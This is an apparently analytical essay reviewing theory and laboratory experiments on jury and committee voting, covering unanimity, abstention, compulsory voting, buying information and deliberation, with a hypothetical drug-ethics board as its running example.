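
Under unanimity, a juror with a signal of innocence votes to convict about 58% of the time. Unanimity convicts innocent people and lets guilty people go more often than a bare majority of seven votes, under which voting one's signal is an equilibrium. The difference in wrongful convictions is small in absolute terms, though, and much of the case against unanimity in this example is that it lets so many guilty people go.

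*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes the trade-off between accuracy and protecting the innocent as possibly illusory. A higher hurdle for conviction may therefore not help people who would accept some loss of accuracy because they think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. In the most extreme result, which the paper calls the "Jury Paradox", the probability of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity does not fall to zero however large the jury becomes.

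Duggan and Martinelli find that the problem doesn't depend on having only two signals. In one of their examples, where the strength of the evidence follows an exponential distribution, a unanimous jury of any size has the same error rates as one juror deciding alone. Suppose incriminating evidence is on average twice as strong against guilty defendants as against innocent ones, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. A unanimous jury then convicts 25% of the innocent and acquits 50% of the guilty, while eleven jurors deciding by simple majority convict 17% of the innocent and acquit 24% of the guilty. Duggan and Martinelli's proof that unanimity has the worse ratio of wrongful to rightful convictions requires a condition on how the evidence is distributed, so the result may not hold for every kind of evidence.

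Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that real juries, unlike those in this model, can fail to reach a verdict, which leads to a mistrial, and can talk before they vote. He identified general conditions under which adding either feature to the model leads jurors to vote according to their signals in equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

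Mistrials matter because they create a second situation in which a juror's vote affects the outcome. If acquittal needs unanimity too, as it does in federal criminal trials, a juror's vote decides between a conviction and a mistrial when the other eleven vote to convict, and between an acquittal and a mistrial when they vote to acquit. When signals are right 80% of the time and the other jurors vote according to theirs, a juror with a signal of innocence is about four times as likely to face eleven votes to acquit as eleven votes to convict. If convicting a guilty defendant and acquitting an innocent one are better than a mistrial by about the same amount, that juror should vote to acquit.

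Coughlan's second change, also a small one, is to add a non-binding straw vote. Duggan and Martinelli note that one such vote lets jurors with two possible signals share everything they know, but that the nuances of a trial are harder to convey in a simple count. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity appears to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that many laboratory participants voted to convict under unanimity despite a signal of innocence.

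I think Coughlan's reply succeeds as a defence of juries more than as a defence of unanimity in general. 

The possibility of a mistrial helps his jurors vote honestly. A board that counts a failed vote as a refusal has no equivalent, but one that sends a doubtful file back for more evidence is closer to his jury.

### Large electorates and small boards

Most of the harm from forced voting disappears in a very large electorate if the number of informed voters grows in proportion to its size. Suppose one voter in nine is an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest vote at random. Nine voters are right 61% of the time, as in the earlier table, 99 voters about 82% of the time, and 999 voters above 99% of the time. Accuracy improves because the experts' average lead for the right option grows in proportion to the electorate, while the lead that random votes produce by chance grows only with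 its square root.

Voting against one's signal matters less in large groups. Krishna and Morgan show that a very large electorate with a common interest almost always chooses correctly under simple majority, whether or not voting is compulsory. The remaining drawback of compulsory voting is the burden of making everyone vote. Duggan and Martinelli prove that errors vanish as a jury grows, for any fixed share of votes required to convict except unanimity.

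A board of five or nine gets little of this protection. One random vote can cancel the vote of its only expert, and adding more uninformed members makes a wrong decision more likely.

But small boards are also where forced voting can do better than the alternative. In the earlier example, with one expert at 0.83 and two non-experts at 0.79, having all three vote gave an accuracy of 0.90, against 0.83 for the expert alone. The accuracy non-experts need for their votes to improve the decision also falls as their number grows. With a cardiologist at 0.90, it drops from 0.75 for two non-experts to about 0.71 for four. If the four are at 0.60, making them vote lowers the board's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.79.

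When everyone must vote, the non-experts also don't have to guess what the others will do. In both of the earlier three-member cases, forced voting rules out the worst arrangement, in which only one non-expert votes. But it also rules out the best arrangement when the expert is much better than the others.

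## What have experiments found?

Whether forced voting would help or harm the heart-drug board depends on what the lawyer and the chaplain would do if they could abstain, and the theory often allows more than one answer. Researchers have tried to find out by paying volunteers, mostly students, to vote in small groups. The experiments have a similar design. One of two jars, boxes or candidates is right, and some or all members get a private hint about which one before the group votes. Everyone in the group earns the same prize if the majority is right, and the experimenter always knows the right answer.

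### Members with no information

Battaglini and colleagues ran the first laboratory test of the swing voter's curse, with 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. Jar A held six white balls and two red ones, and jar B held six white and two yellow. Each member drew a ball in private. Only a coloured ball gave any information, and it identified the jar for certain. Nobody knew how many others were informed. Each member earned 80 cents for a correct group decision and 5 cents for a wrong one. The computer reshuffled the groups after each of the 30 rounds. In some rounds it also cast two or four votes for jar A to represent partisans.

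The informed members voted for the right jar all 422 times. The uninformed members behaved as follows.

| Chance that A is right | Partisan votes for A | Voted A | Voted B | Abstained | Predicted to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.5% | 8% | 91% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 6% | 43% | 51% | 64% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4% | 77% | 19% | 24% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 20% | 7% | 73% | 100% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 6% | 30% | 63% | 67% |
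| 5/9 | 4 | 4% | 58% | 38% | 27% |

The more partisans there were, the more often uninformed members voted for B, even when B was less likely to be right. This contradicts a simpler theory, that people vote when they feel confident and otherwise abstain. Under that theory, uninformed members would have ignored the partisans, and any who voted when A was more likely to be right would have voted for A. Only the fourth row gives the theory some support, and that comes mostly from one session, in which uninformed members voted for A 30% of the time.

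Some of the difference between the 91% and the 73% may be due to inexperience, though. The students with even odds voted without partisans in their last ten rounds, after 20 rounds of practice, while the others did so in their first ten.

*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008) repeated the experiment with committees three times the size. Uninformed members again abstained when there were no partisans and offset them when there were. But accuracy fell more than predicted as the number of partisans grew. With 12 partisans, even odds and the partisans on the wrong side, efficiency was 0.50, against a predicted 0.98. The 0.50 figure comes from only five elections, and from a table that Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2008) corrected after finding coding errors in the published version.

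The Princeton figures above are from a 2005 working paper. A journal published the study in 2010, and Mengel and Rivas say the published results on accuracy, turnout and margins of victory are in line with the theory.

### Non-experts who know who the expert is

Morton and Tyran tested the lawyer's situation, in which non-experts do have some evidence, with 141 people in Copenhagen. They played in groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round the computer chose who would get the more accurate signal and told all three members how accurate each signal was. After the vote, members saw what everyone had chosen and whether the group had been right. Each member gained 30 points if the group was right and lost 70 if it was wrong.

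The first two rows of the table are the earlier numerical cases, one with a much better expert and one with a slightly better one. In the last two rows, all three members were equally accurate, so the abstention figure covers them all.

| Accuracy of the three signals | Best choice for non-experts | Non-experts who abstained | Group accuracy | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | abstain | 92% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
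| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | vote | 42% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | vote | 32% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | vote | 6% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | vote | 7% | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The third and fourth rows come from the same 42 people. Their own accuracy was 0.79 in both, but they abstained 32% of the time when both colleagues had an accuracy of 0.83 (third row) and 6% of the time when their colleagues were equally accurate (fourth row). Abstaining in the third row was a clear mistake, as it would be for the lawyer on a board with two cardiologists, because the two experts almost always voted. The equal-accuracy rounds came last for these people, so practice might explain part of the difference. But the people in the fifth row had equally accurate signals in their first rounds and abstained almost as rarely.

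On average, non-experts abstained far less often when the gap between them and the expert was small, but individuals differed. Of the 72 who played both of the first two cases, half mostly abstained when the expert was much better informed and mostly voted when the expert was only slightly better informed. Another 47% mostly abstained in both.

Such a mixture makes it hard for a group to settle on one pattern. In the second case, all three members voted their signals in 41% of decisions, and only the expert did so in 30%. In another 22%, the expert and just one non-expert voted their signals, which is the worst of the three arrangements.

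Forced voting would have prevented that. If everyone votes their signal, accuracy should be 0.83 when the expert is much better and 0.90 when the expert is only slightly better. The groups that could abstain achieved 0.87 and 0.84. On these figures, the right to abstain raised accuracy by about four percentage points in the first case and lowered it by about six in the second. But the figures for forced voting are calculations, since Morton and Tyran didn't run a version without abstention. Real groups would probably fall short of them, because groups with equal signals came in three to six points below the theory even though all three members voted in most of them. The differences in observed accuracy among the first four rows are also not statistically significant.

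Practice had mixed effects. When the expert was much better informed, non-experts learned to abstain more over the rounds. Those who had started with equal signals were slower to defer, and abstained 83% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for the others. When the expert was only slightly better informed, non-experts who had already played 30 rounds with a much better informed expert abstained 44% of the time, compared with 40% for those new to the game. Voting experience alone therefore did not stop non-experts from deferring too much, although the earlier rounds had rewarded deference.

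These numbers also come from a working paper, dated 2008. Bhattacharya and colleagues summarise the 2011 journal version the same way, reporting that non-experts abstain when the theory predicts they will, and sometimes when it predicts they won't.

### Do people vote against their own evidence?

Members of the Princeton and Copenhagen groups could always abstain. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared forced voting with voluntary voting, using the Red and Blue signals described earlier, where a blue signal is stronger evidence than a red one. They recruited 216 undergraduates in Pittsburgh, who voted in groups of nine for 20 rounds, with new groups each round. Each member earned a dollar if the group was right. A third of the students had to vote and a third could abstain. The rest could also abstain and received a bonus of up to ten cents when they did, so voting had a small cost.

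| | Forced to vote | Free to abstain | Free to abstain, with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-signal voters who voted Blue: predicted | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Red-signal voters who voted Blue: observed | 10.4% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Turnout with a red signal: predicted | 100% | 54% | 27% |
| Turnout with a red signal: observed | 100% | 71% | 41% |
| Turnout with a blue signal: predicted | 100% | 100% | 55% |
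| Turnout with a blue signal: observed | 100% | 94% | 70% |

People voted against the weaker signal more often when they had to vote, as the theory predicts, but the increase was smaller than predicted. Some of the 10.4% must be mistakes, because members with a blue signal had no reason to vote Red, yet they did so about 2% of the time under forced voting.

The difference between forced voting and free abstention is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each rule had only four sessions, and in one of the sessions with free abstention, 11% of red-signal voters voted Blue, as many as under forced voting. The difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level over all 20 rounds (p = 0.075), but it is over the last ten (p = 0.042).

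A unanimity rule gives people a much stronger reason to vote against their evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, the first published experiment of this kind, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found many participants doing so. Bhattacharya and colleagues put the share at 30% to 50%, which is consistent with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium. Nobody could abstain and all the members were equally well informed, so the experiment supports the claim that forced voting can distort the votes of equally competent people, but it can't show what happens when one member is an expert.

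Mengel and Rivas tested their own theory about shared reports in an experiment where members could abstain. They varied whether one option was known in advance to be more likely to be correct. When both were equally likely, fewer than 10% of voters went against their private signals. When one was more likely, 40% to 80% did, depending on how accurate the signals were. Much of this voting against signals was sensible, but people abstained too little and gave too little weight to the accuracy of their own signals. As a result, groups with better private information sometimes made worse decisions.

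Mengel and Rivas also describe an experiment by Kawamura and Vlaseros in which nobody could abstain and everyone saw both a private signal and an expert's opinion. Voters gave the expert's opinion too much weight, so forcing people to vote doesn't stop them from deferring. If the cardiologist has already spoken, the lawyer and the chaplain can vote the same way, and the board loses whatever their own evidence could have added.

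### Did forced voting make the decisions worse?

In the Pittsburgh experiment, the theory predicted that groups would be right 90.3% of the time under forced voting, 93.1% under free abstention and 85.4% when abstaining earned a bonus. The groups were right between 85% and 90% of the time under all three rules. The rules ranked in the predicted order, but the differences were not significant.

This is weak evidence that forced voting is harmless. Groups made only 160 decisions under each rule, and with so few, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two rules by about three percentage points. The predicted gap between forced voting and free abstention is small, slightly less than that. A rough calculation suggests that an experiment would need about 1,500 decisions under each rule to detect it reliably.

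The students who could abstain also did so less often than they should have in theory. Those with a red signal abstained 29% of the time instead of 46%. Bhattacharya and colleagues speculate that people may have disliked choosing an option labelled "no choice".

All nine members in this experiment drew from the same jar, and the better informed were those who happened to draw a blue ball, so the group had no one like the cardiologist. The loss from forced voting could be larger on a board where some members know nothing and others know a great deal.

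### Spoiled ballots and a printed blank option

In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro tested groups that were more like that kind of board. They put 276 people in Sydney into groups of six. Three members of each group got a hint that was right 90% of the time, and the other three got a sheet that said "No Hint". Everyone knew about this split. Each member earned $15 if the group's choice was right and $5 if it was wrong.

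People voted only once, on a paper ballot handed in inside an envelope. An empty envelope counted as abstaining. Voting cost 20 cents, and where it was compulsory, anyone who abstained lost $5. Half the ballots included a blank option, an official way to vote for neither candidate. The instructions explained what would make a ballot invalid but did not encourage anyone to spoil one.

Nearly all the informed members voted for the candidate their hint favoured. The table lists the choices of the uninformed members, with 33 or 36 people in each row.

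| | Voted for a candidate | Abstained | Chose the blank option | Spoiled the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 55% | 45% | not offered | 0% |
| Voluntary, blank option | 33% | 45% | 21% | 0% |
| Compulsory | 86% | 0% | not offered | 14% |
| Compulsory, blank option | 58% | 3% | 39% | 0% |

The 14% who spoiled their ballots were five people. Four handed in an empty ballot, and the fifth wrote in a blank option by hand. Spoiling the ballot was the only way to stay neutral that didn't cost $5, but most people in their position voted for a candidate instead. When the ballot offered a blank option, many more people stayed neutral and nobody spoiled a ballot. The fall in votes for a candidate under compulsory voting, from 86% to 58%, is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The fall in spoiled ballots is borderline (p = 0.054), and the fall in votes for a candidate under voluntary voting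 is not significant on the same test.

With only one decision per group, the experiment is too small to measure accuracy well, but Ambrus and colleagues derive a formula for it. The formula assumes that uninformed members who vote are equally likely to choose either candidate. With the shares in the table, it gives an accuracy of 0.88 for compulsory voting without a blank option and 0.91 with one. For voluntary voting, it gives 0.91 without a blank option and 0.93 with one. If all three uninformed members voted, accuracy would be 0.86, and if all three stayed neutral, 0.97. So adding a blank option to a compulsory ballot would raise accuracy here about as much as making the vote voluntary.

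More surprisingly, 55% of people with no information paid 20 cents to vote when they could have abstained. Ambrus and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people feel bad about not voting properly. They estimate that 45% of people object to doing anything other than voting for a candidate, and that only 14% have no such feelings. They concede that some people may just have wanted a chance of being on the winning side. The uninformed members expected one another's votes to split roughly evenly, so mistaken beliefs about the others don't seem to be the reason they paid.

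### Too much deference or too little?

In the Copenhagen experiment, people with useful evidence often deferred when they should have voted. More than half of the uninformed people in the Sydney experiment voted, though they should have abstained. In experiments where people can buy information, many who choose to stay uninformed also vote. Differences between the experiments may explain these opposite tendencies.

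One difference between the experiments is whether people were told that a colleague knew more. In Copenhagen, the screen showed every member's accuracy in every round, and people with the same evidence abstained much more often when someone else's was even slightly better. In Pittsburgh, members had to work out that a red signal was weaker than a blue one, and those with a red signal abstained too little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the uninformed people in Sydney knew that three members of their group had good hints.

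Practice probably matters too. The people in Sydney voted once and never saw the effect of their votes. In both Princeton and Copenhagen, people voted dozens of times and abstained more often over time when that was the better choice.

The ballot design may have contributed. In Copenhagen, participants could choose red, blue or abstain. In Sydney, when the ballot had no blank option, participants who wanted to stay neutral had to return an empty envelope or spoil the ballot. Under voluntary voting, two thirds of uninformed participants stayed neutral when the ballot had a blank option, compared with 45% when it didn't.

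No experiment here varied all of these features separately, so this explanation is partly guesswork. It fits the idea that people follow two rules of thumb. One is to let the experts decide, as Morton and Tyran put it, and the other is to vote when asked to. Neither requires people to work out whether their own vote would improve the decision. An obvious expert triggers the first rule, and an official-looking ballot with no blank option triggers the second.

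The heart-drug board has more in common with the Copenhagen groups. It meets repeatedly, and everyone knows who the cardiologist is. If its members behave as those groups did, the lawyer and the chaplain will use a right to abstain well when the cardiologist is much better informed, but will defer too much when the cardiologist is only slightly better informed. Forced voting would reduce the board's accuracy in the first case and might improve it in the second. But the Copenhagen groups learned after every vote whether they had been right. An ethics board may wait years to find out whether a trial it approved was safe, and may never learn whether one it refused would have been.

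## Does a duty to vote make members better informed?

So far, members have had no choice about whether they have evidence, but on a real board they can decide how much of it to read. The heart-drug file might run to 400 pages, and the lawyer can spend a weekend on it or skim the summary. The best argument for forced voting is that it gives her a reason to read the file. She can no longer skip it, abstain and let the others decide, and she knows that a careless vote could lead the board to the wrong decision.

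### Three members and a long file

In a simple example, three equally able members know nothing until they study the file. Studying takes effort and gives a member a signal that is right 75% of the time. Members who haven't studied abstain if allowed and otherwise vote at random. Yes and no are equally likely to be right, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Members who have studied | Accuracy if members can abstain | Accuracy under forced voting |
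|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When members can abstain, having a second member study does not improve accuracy. If the two agree, the result is the same as if only the first had studied, and if they disagree, a coin toss breaks the tie. Under forced voting, the second member's study raises accuracy by 0.125 because an informed vote replaces a random one.

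Each member compares this gain with the effort of studying. Suppose members study only if doing so raises the board's accuracy by more than 0.10. If abstention is allowed, one member studies, because the first to study adds 0.25 and a second would add nothing. If voting is compulsory, two members study, because the first and second each add 0.125 and a third would add only 0.094. The duty to vote doubles the number of members who study, but the board's accuracy is 0.75 either way.

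If studying costs 0.15, one member still studies when abstention is allowed. Under forced voting nobody does, because even the first member to study would gain only 0.125. The other two would vote at random and could outvote that member. The board's accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

The argument for forced voting does work when studying is cheap. At a cost of 0.08, all three members study if they must vote, and accuracy is 0.84. If they can abstain, the board may get stuck with one studious member and an accuracy of 0.75, because nobody gains by being the second to study. (All three studying is also an equilibrium, but the members would have to get there together.)

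Members also study less than would be best for the group, because each one counts only their own benefit and relies on others' preparation, which is called free riding. If studying takes each member 0.10 units of effort, going from one studious member to three would take 0.20 more effort and raise the group's accuracy by 0.094, a total benefit of 0.28 across the three members. Neither rule leads all three to study.

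### Buying evidence in the laboratory

In *The curse of uninformed voting*, Großer and Seebauer (2013) tested the argument with 220 students in Cologne, who voted in groups of three or seven. Each member could buy a signal that was correct 75% of the time for 25 points, and every member received 200 points if the group chose correctly. Each student played 30 rounds under forced voting and 30 with the right to abstain, in new groups each round. After each vote, students saw the vote count for each option, but not who had bought a signal.

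| | Three, free to abstain | Three, forced | Seven, free to abstain | Seven, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who bought a signal | 35% | 47% | 27% | 38% |
| Signals per group | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 2.67 |
| Uninformed members who voted | 39% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 62.0% | 68.8% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| Net gain per member, in points | 15.3 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 28.4 |

The last row compares a member's average earnings per round, after paying for signals, with the 100 points they could expect if nobody bought one.

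People bought more information when they had to vote, in groups of three and groups of seven. Forced voting also produced significantly better decisions in groups of three, but the difference of three percentage points in groups of seven was not significant. These figures come from the working paper. The journal version, Großer and Seebauer (2016), reports the same effect on buying.

The price of information equaled the value of a 0.125 gain in accuracy, which is the most that a member of a forced group of three can gain by buying it. Members of those groups therefore had no clear reason to buy, yet they bought nearly half the time. The working paper also gives an equilibrium in which they buy 61.5% of the time, but this conflicts with the arithmetic above, since a member whose colleagues may both have bought information gains less than the price. In forced groups of seven, theory predicts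 that nobody buys, but 38% did.

Forced voting did better partly because people used the right to abstain badly. About four in ten members without a signal voted even when they could abstain. In groups of seven, these votes turned a right decision into a wrong one in 12% of rounds and a wrong one into a right one in only 3%. Großer and Seebauer recalculated the results as if every member without a signal had abstained. Groups of seven would then have been right about 74% of the time, compared with 69% under forced voting, but groups of three only about 65%, compared with 68.8%.

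Even after that recalculation, the groups of three fall short of the 0.75 that one studious member can achieve alone, although each group bought about one signal on average. The signals were spread unevenly across rounds. If three members each buy independently 35% of the time, then in more than a quarter of rounds nobody buys. Members of a real board could avoid this by agreeing who will read the file.

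None of the four arrangements did well. A single member who always bought a signal and decided for everyone would have been right 75% of the time, and the net gain would have been 42 points per member in a group of three and 46 in a group of seven.

The extra studying might also not last. Students bought less information as the rounds went on under both rules. In groups of three, the difference between the rules was not significant in the first 30 rounds and became clear only after the students switched rules. In groups of seven, it was significant in both halves.

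### When information costs more

Großer and Seebauer charged only one price for information, so they couldn't test whether forced voting discourages members from buying it when it is expensive. Meyer and Rentschler, in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, varied the price in groups of five students in Utah. Voting cost 2 points, and finding out which option was which cost 3, 9 or 15.

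When information was priced at 3, people bought more of it if they had to vote. At a price of 9, the difference was not significant, and at 15, they bought more if they could abstain (p = 0.007). Forced voting can therefore increase or reduce the number of informed voters, much as in the three-member example.

The reasons differ slightly, though. Meyer and Rentschler's students did not have a common interest, since each had a position on a scale from 1 to 100 and wanted the option closer to it. When they could abstain, people who stayed uninformed could also save the cost of voting, which made ignorance more attractive. But fewer people then voted, so each vote was more likely to decide the outcome and information was worth more. The first effect matters most when information is cheap, and the second when it is expensive.

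Voting takes board members almost no effort, and in Meyer and Rentschler's model, forced voting never makes more people informed when voting takes no effort. The result is more favourable in the three-member example when studying takes little effort, because the members have a common interest and so a second studious member is of no use unless the third also votes. A board whose members want different things has less reason to expect this benefit.

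### Free riding on larger boards

A member of a large board has less reason to study, because one vote is less likely to matter. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, give the condition for a board on which everyone must vote. A member should study if

(*x* − 1/2) × *P* ≥ *c*,

where *x* is the accuracy that studying gives, *P* is the probability that the member's vote is pivotal, and *c* is the cost of studying as a share of what a correct decision is worth to that member. If nobody else has studied, *P* is 0.50 on a board of three, 0.31 on a board of seven and 0.23 on a board of thirteen. With *x* = 0.7, the gain from studying is then 0.10, 0.06 and 0.045.

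Bhattacharya and colleagues also summarise the earlier theory. Persico showed that members generally study less than would be best for the group, and that there is a best committee size for any given accuracy and voting rule. Mukhopadhaya found that committees above that size can do worse than smaller ones, though Bhattacharya and colleagues say the loss may be modest. Martinelli let members choose how much to learn. If the first bit of information takes almost no effort to get, voters learn a little even in a large electorate, and what they learn can add up to a good decision.

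In the 2017 experiment, 368 students in Pittsburgh had to vote in every round and could buy a signal before voting. The table shows the results for signals with an accuracy of 0.7. The signal's cost is in points, and a correct decision was worth 100 points.

| Group size | Cost | Bought: predicted | Bought: observed | Correct: predicted | Correct: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
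| 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |

In groups of seven and thirteen, people bought more information than predicted. At a cost of 8, groups of thirteen were predicted to do no better than a coin toss, but they made better decisions than groups of three. Free riding was much weaker than the theory implies, which is encouraging for larger boards. In groups of three, however, people bought too little information when the cost was low, which is where a duty to vote ought to work best.

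Some of these gaps were bound to appear, because students could only buy too much information where the prediction was that nobody would buy, and too little where it was that everybody would. Bhattacharya and colleagues fit the results fairly well with a model in which people make mistakes and dislike risk. Some students also seem to have ignored the rest of the group and bought information as if they were deciding alone.

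Free riding was clearer when the signal was always right. The share of members who bought it fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and the share of correct decisions fell from 99% to 95%. Members can more easily leave buying the signal to a colleague when anyone who buys it is certain to learn the answer.

The experiment shows that many people will study when they have to vote, even when their own effort is unlikely to change the result. But because nobody could abstain, we can't tell whether the duty to vote made them study.

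### Members who think they already know

The argument for forced voting assumes that members recognise their own ignorance. *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in Mexico City that casts doubt on this. Members of committees of three or seven could abstain, and each privately learned what a signal would cost them. Under majority rule, members should have bought the signal if it was cheap enough and abstained otherwise. Many voted without buying it, and members who usually voted when uninformed were also much less likely to buy the signal.

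Elbittar and colleagues attribute this to members' hunches. They estimate that about 40% of members leaned towards one option for no good reason and treated the feeling as evidence. A duty to vote gives these members no new reason to study, because they would have voted anyway and see little to gain from information when they already feel they know the answer. In Elbittar and colleagues' model, unbiased members become more willing to buy information when some of their colleagues are biased, but not by enough to make up for the bias.

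Hunches can't explain all uninformed voting. In Meyer and Rentschler's experiment, people who hadn't paid for information saw two options with identical labels, so they had no basis for a hunch. Between 15% and 20% of them still paid to vote when they could have abstained. Großer and Seebauer suggest that some people may be embarrassed to abstain, or may fear that others will stop studying if they see that someone else hasn't studied.

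### When studying doesn't help

In all of these experiments, anyone who paid got useful evidence. That may not be true for the lawyer on the heart-drug board, who can learn a good deal from the consent form in an evening but might learn nothing useful from a weekend with the heart-rhythm data. In that case, *x* in the condition above is 0.5 and the gain from studying is zero, however little effort it takes and however likely her vote is to be pivotal. If a weekend's work raises her accuracy to 0.55, the gain on a board of three is at most about 0.025.

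Having an expert on the committee weakens the argument further. Suppose the cardiologist already has an accuracy of 0.90, and the lawyer and the chaplain can each reach 0.75 by studying.

| Non-experts who have studied | Accuracy under forced voting |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.70 |
| one | 0.825 |
| both | 0.90 |

The committee matches the 0.90 accuracy that the cardiologist would achieve alone only if both other members study. At a cost of 0.10, only one of them will, because the second would add only 0.075 by studying too, so the committee's accuracy stays at 0.825.

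A duty to vote is therefore most useful on a small board of roughly equal members who could all judge the file if they read it, but who might otherwise leave the reading to one another. It helps little when judging the file takes years of training that members lack. Votes don't show which problem a board has, since a yes from someone who has read all 400 pages looks the same as a yes from someone who has read none. Großer and Seebauer suggest random checks on what members know, which would at least identify members who had not opened the file.

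## Do discussion, reputation and differing values change the result?

Most of the committees described so far voted without talking first, which real boards rarely do. The cardiologist would normally explain the heart-rhythm data to the others, and the lawyer could ask questions about it. If everyone honestly shares what they know, the non-experts may be as well informed as the experts by the time they vote, and it would then hardly matter whether anyone could abstain.

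### Talking before the vote

Suppose the cardiologist is right 90% of the time and the other four members are each right 65% of the time. If they all say which way their evidence points and how much they trust it, the board can weigh the evidence instead of counting votes. The odds that the cardiologist is right are 9 to 1. If all four non-experts disagree with the cardiologist, their combined odds are about 12 to 1. If only three disagree and the fourth sides with the cardiologist, the odds in favour of the three fall to about 3.4 to 1.

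The board should therefore follow the cardiologist unless all four other members disagree, which makes it right 90.4% of the time. Without discussion, it would be right 84.2% of the time if all five members voted according to their own signals and 90% of the time if only the cardiologist voted.

After such a discussion, all five can vote for the option they have settled on. Requiring everyone to vote then does no harm, and it doesn't matter whether the proposal needs three votes or four.

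Gerardi and Yariv (2006) prove a general version of this in *Deliberative Voting*. If members can talk freely before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. In the proof, members first agree on an option and then all vote for it, so no single vote can change the result and nobody gains by voting differently. Whether members are honest in the discussion depends on how their information affects the decision, not on the voting rule. The result extends to ballots that allow abstention, as long as no single member can block an option. Unanimity rules fail that condition and have fewer equilibrium outcomes.

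This result describes what is possible, which includes discussions that everybody ignores. Austen-Smith and Feddersen also object, in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, that the proof depends on everyone voting the same way after the talk. A member might then vote for the option she likes least because her vote can't change the outcome. Gerardi and Yariv reply that the result still holds if members avoid votes that could only hurt them and none of them is a blind partisan.

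Laboratory groups seem to benefit from discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Goeree and Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion. The three rules led to clearly different decisions when participants couldn't talk. Discussion made those differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. A straw vote without discussion seems to work less well. Gerardi and Yariv note that participants in the jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues revealed their evidence in the straw vote, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicts.

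### When members weigh mistakes differently

Members who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and this gives them a reason to misrepresent what they know. In an example adapted from Gerardi and Yariv, four members each have a signal that is correct 75% of the time, and before the signals are considered, a drug is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Two bold members would approve it if it were at least 40% likely to be safe, while two cautious members want at least 60%. If three of the four signals are favourable, the drug is 90% likely to be safe and everyone wants to approve it. If only two are favourable, it is 50% likely to be safe and only the bold members want to approve it.

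Suppose the board approves whenever at least two members report favourable evidence. A cautious member with favourable evidence can change the decision only if exactly one of the other three reports is favourable. There are then only two favourable signals, including her own, which isn't enough for her to want approval, so she does better to report that her evidence is unfavourable. If the board instead requires three favourable reports, a bold member with unfavourable evidence does better to report that it is favourable.

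A member of a real board can slant the discussion without lying. A cautious cardiologist, for example, could spend ten minutes on one worrying heart trace and pass quickly over the reassuring ones.

According to *Communication compatible voting rules* (2013), honest discussion is possible only with very little disagreement if members' preferences are private and unrelated to one another. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that members can talk honestly even when disagreement is likely, but only if members of every type are optimistic that a majority shares their preferences. On a board with two opposed camps, this means both must be optimistic that they are the majority, and at least one must be wrong.

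The voting rule can matter again when members have private preferences and each makes one public statement before voting. In a three-member model of this by Austen-Smith and Feddersen, which Gerardi and Yariv summarise, majority rule leads members to share more information and make fewer mistakes than unanimity does.

The lawyer may therefore still know less than the cardiologist after an hour of discussion. She can use what she hears to check her own reading, much as members do in *Communication and Voting With Double-Sided Information* (2003). There, a member whose evidence goes against her preferences votes with the evidence only if a colleague's message confirms it. But if the lawyer suspects that the cardiologist is slanting the evidence, she also has less reason to abstain and let someone with different priorities decide.

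Committee members can fail to share information even when they all want the same thing. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of drug and device committees, reviews research showing that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know. Explaining specialist knowledge takes effort, and a member who raises an unfamiliar point risks looking foolish.

### Looking competent

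Abstaining can be embarrassing because it suggests that a member has nothing to contribute. Suppose, for example, that half of all board members are well informed and choose correctly with probability 0.90, while the other half can only guess. Observers don't know which members are informed, but they eventually learn which option was right.

If everyone votes, observers will think that a member who was right is 64% likely to be well informed, and that a member who was wrong is 17% likely to be. On average, they will think a member who guesses is about 40% likely to be well informed. If observers take any abstention as a sign of ignorance, they will put that likelihood at zero for a member who abstains, so guessing is much better for a member's reputation.

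Bluffing may also seem harmless. As shown earlier, two members who guess lower a one-expert board's chance of deciding correctly from 0.90 to 0.70, but one guesser alone lowers it just as much. So once the chaplain has decided to bluff, the lawyer can bluff too without making the decision any worse.

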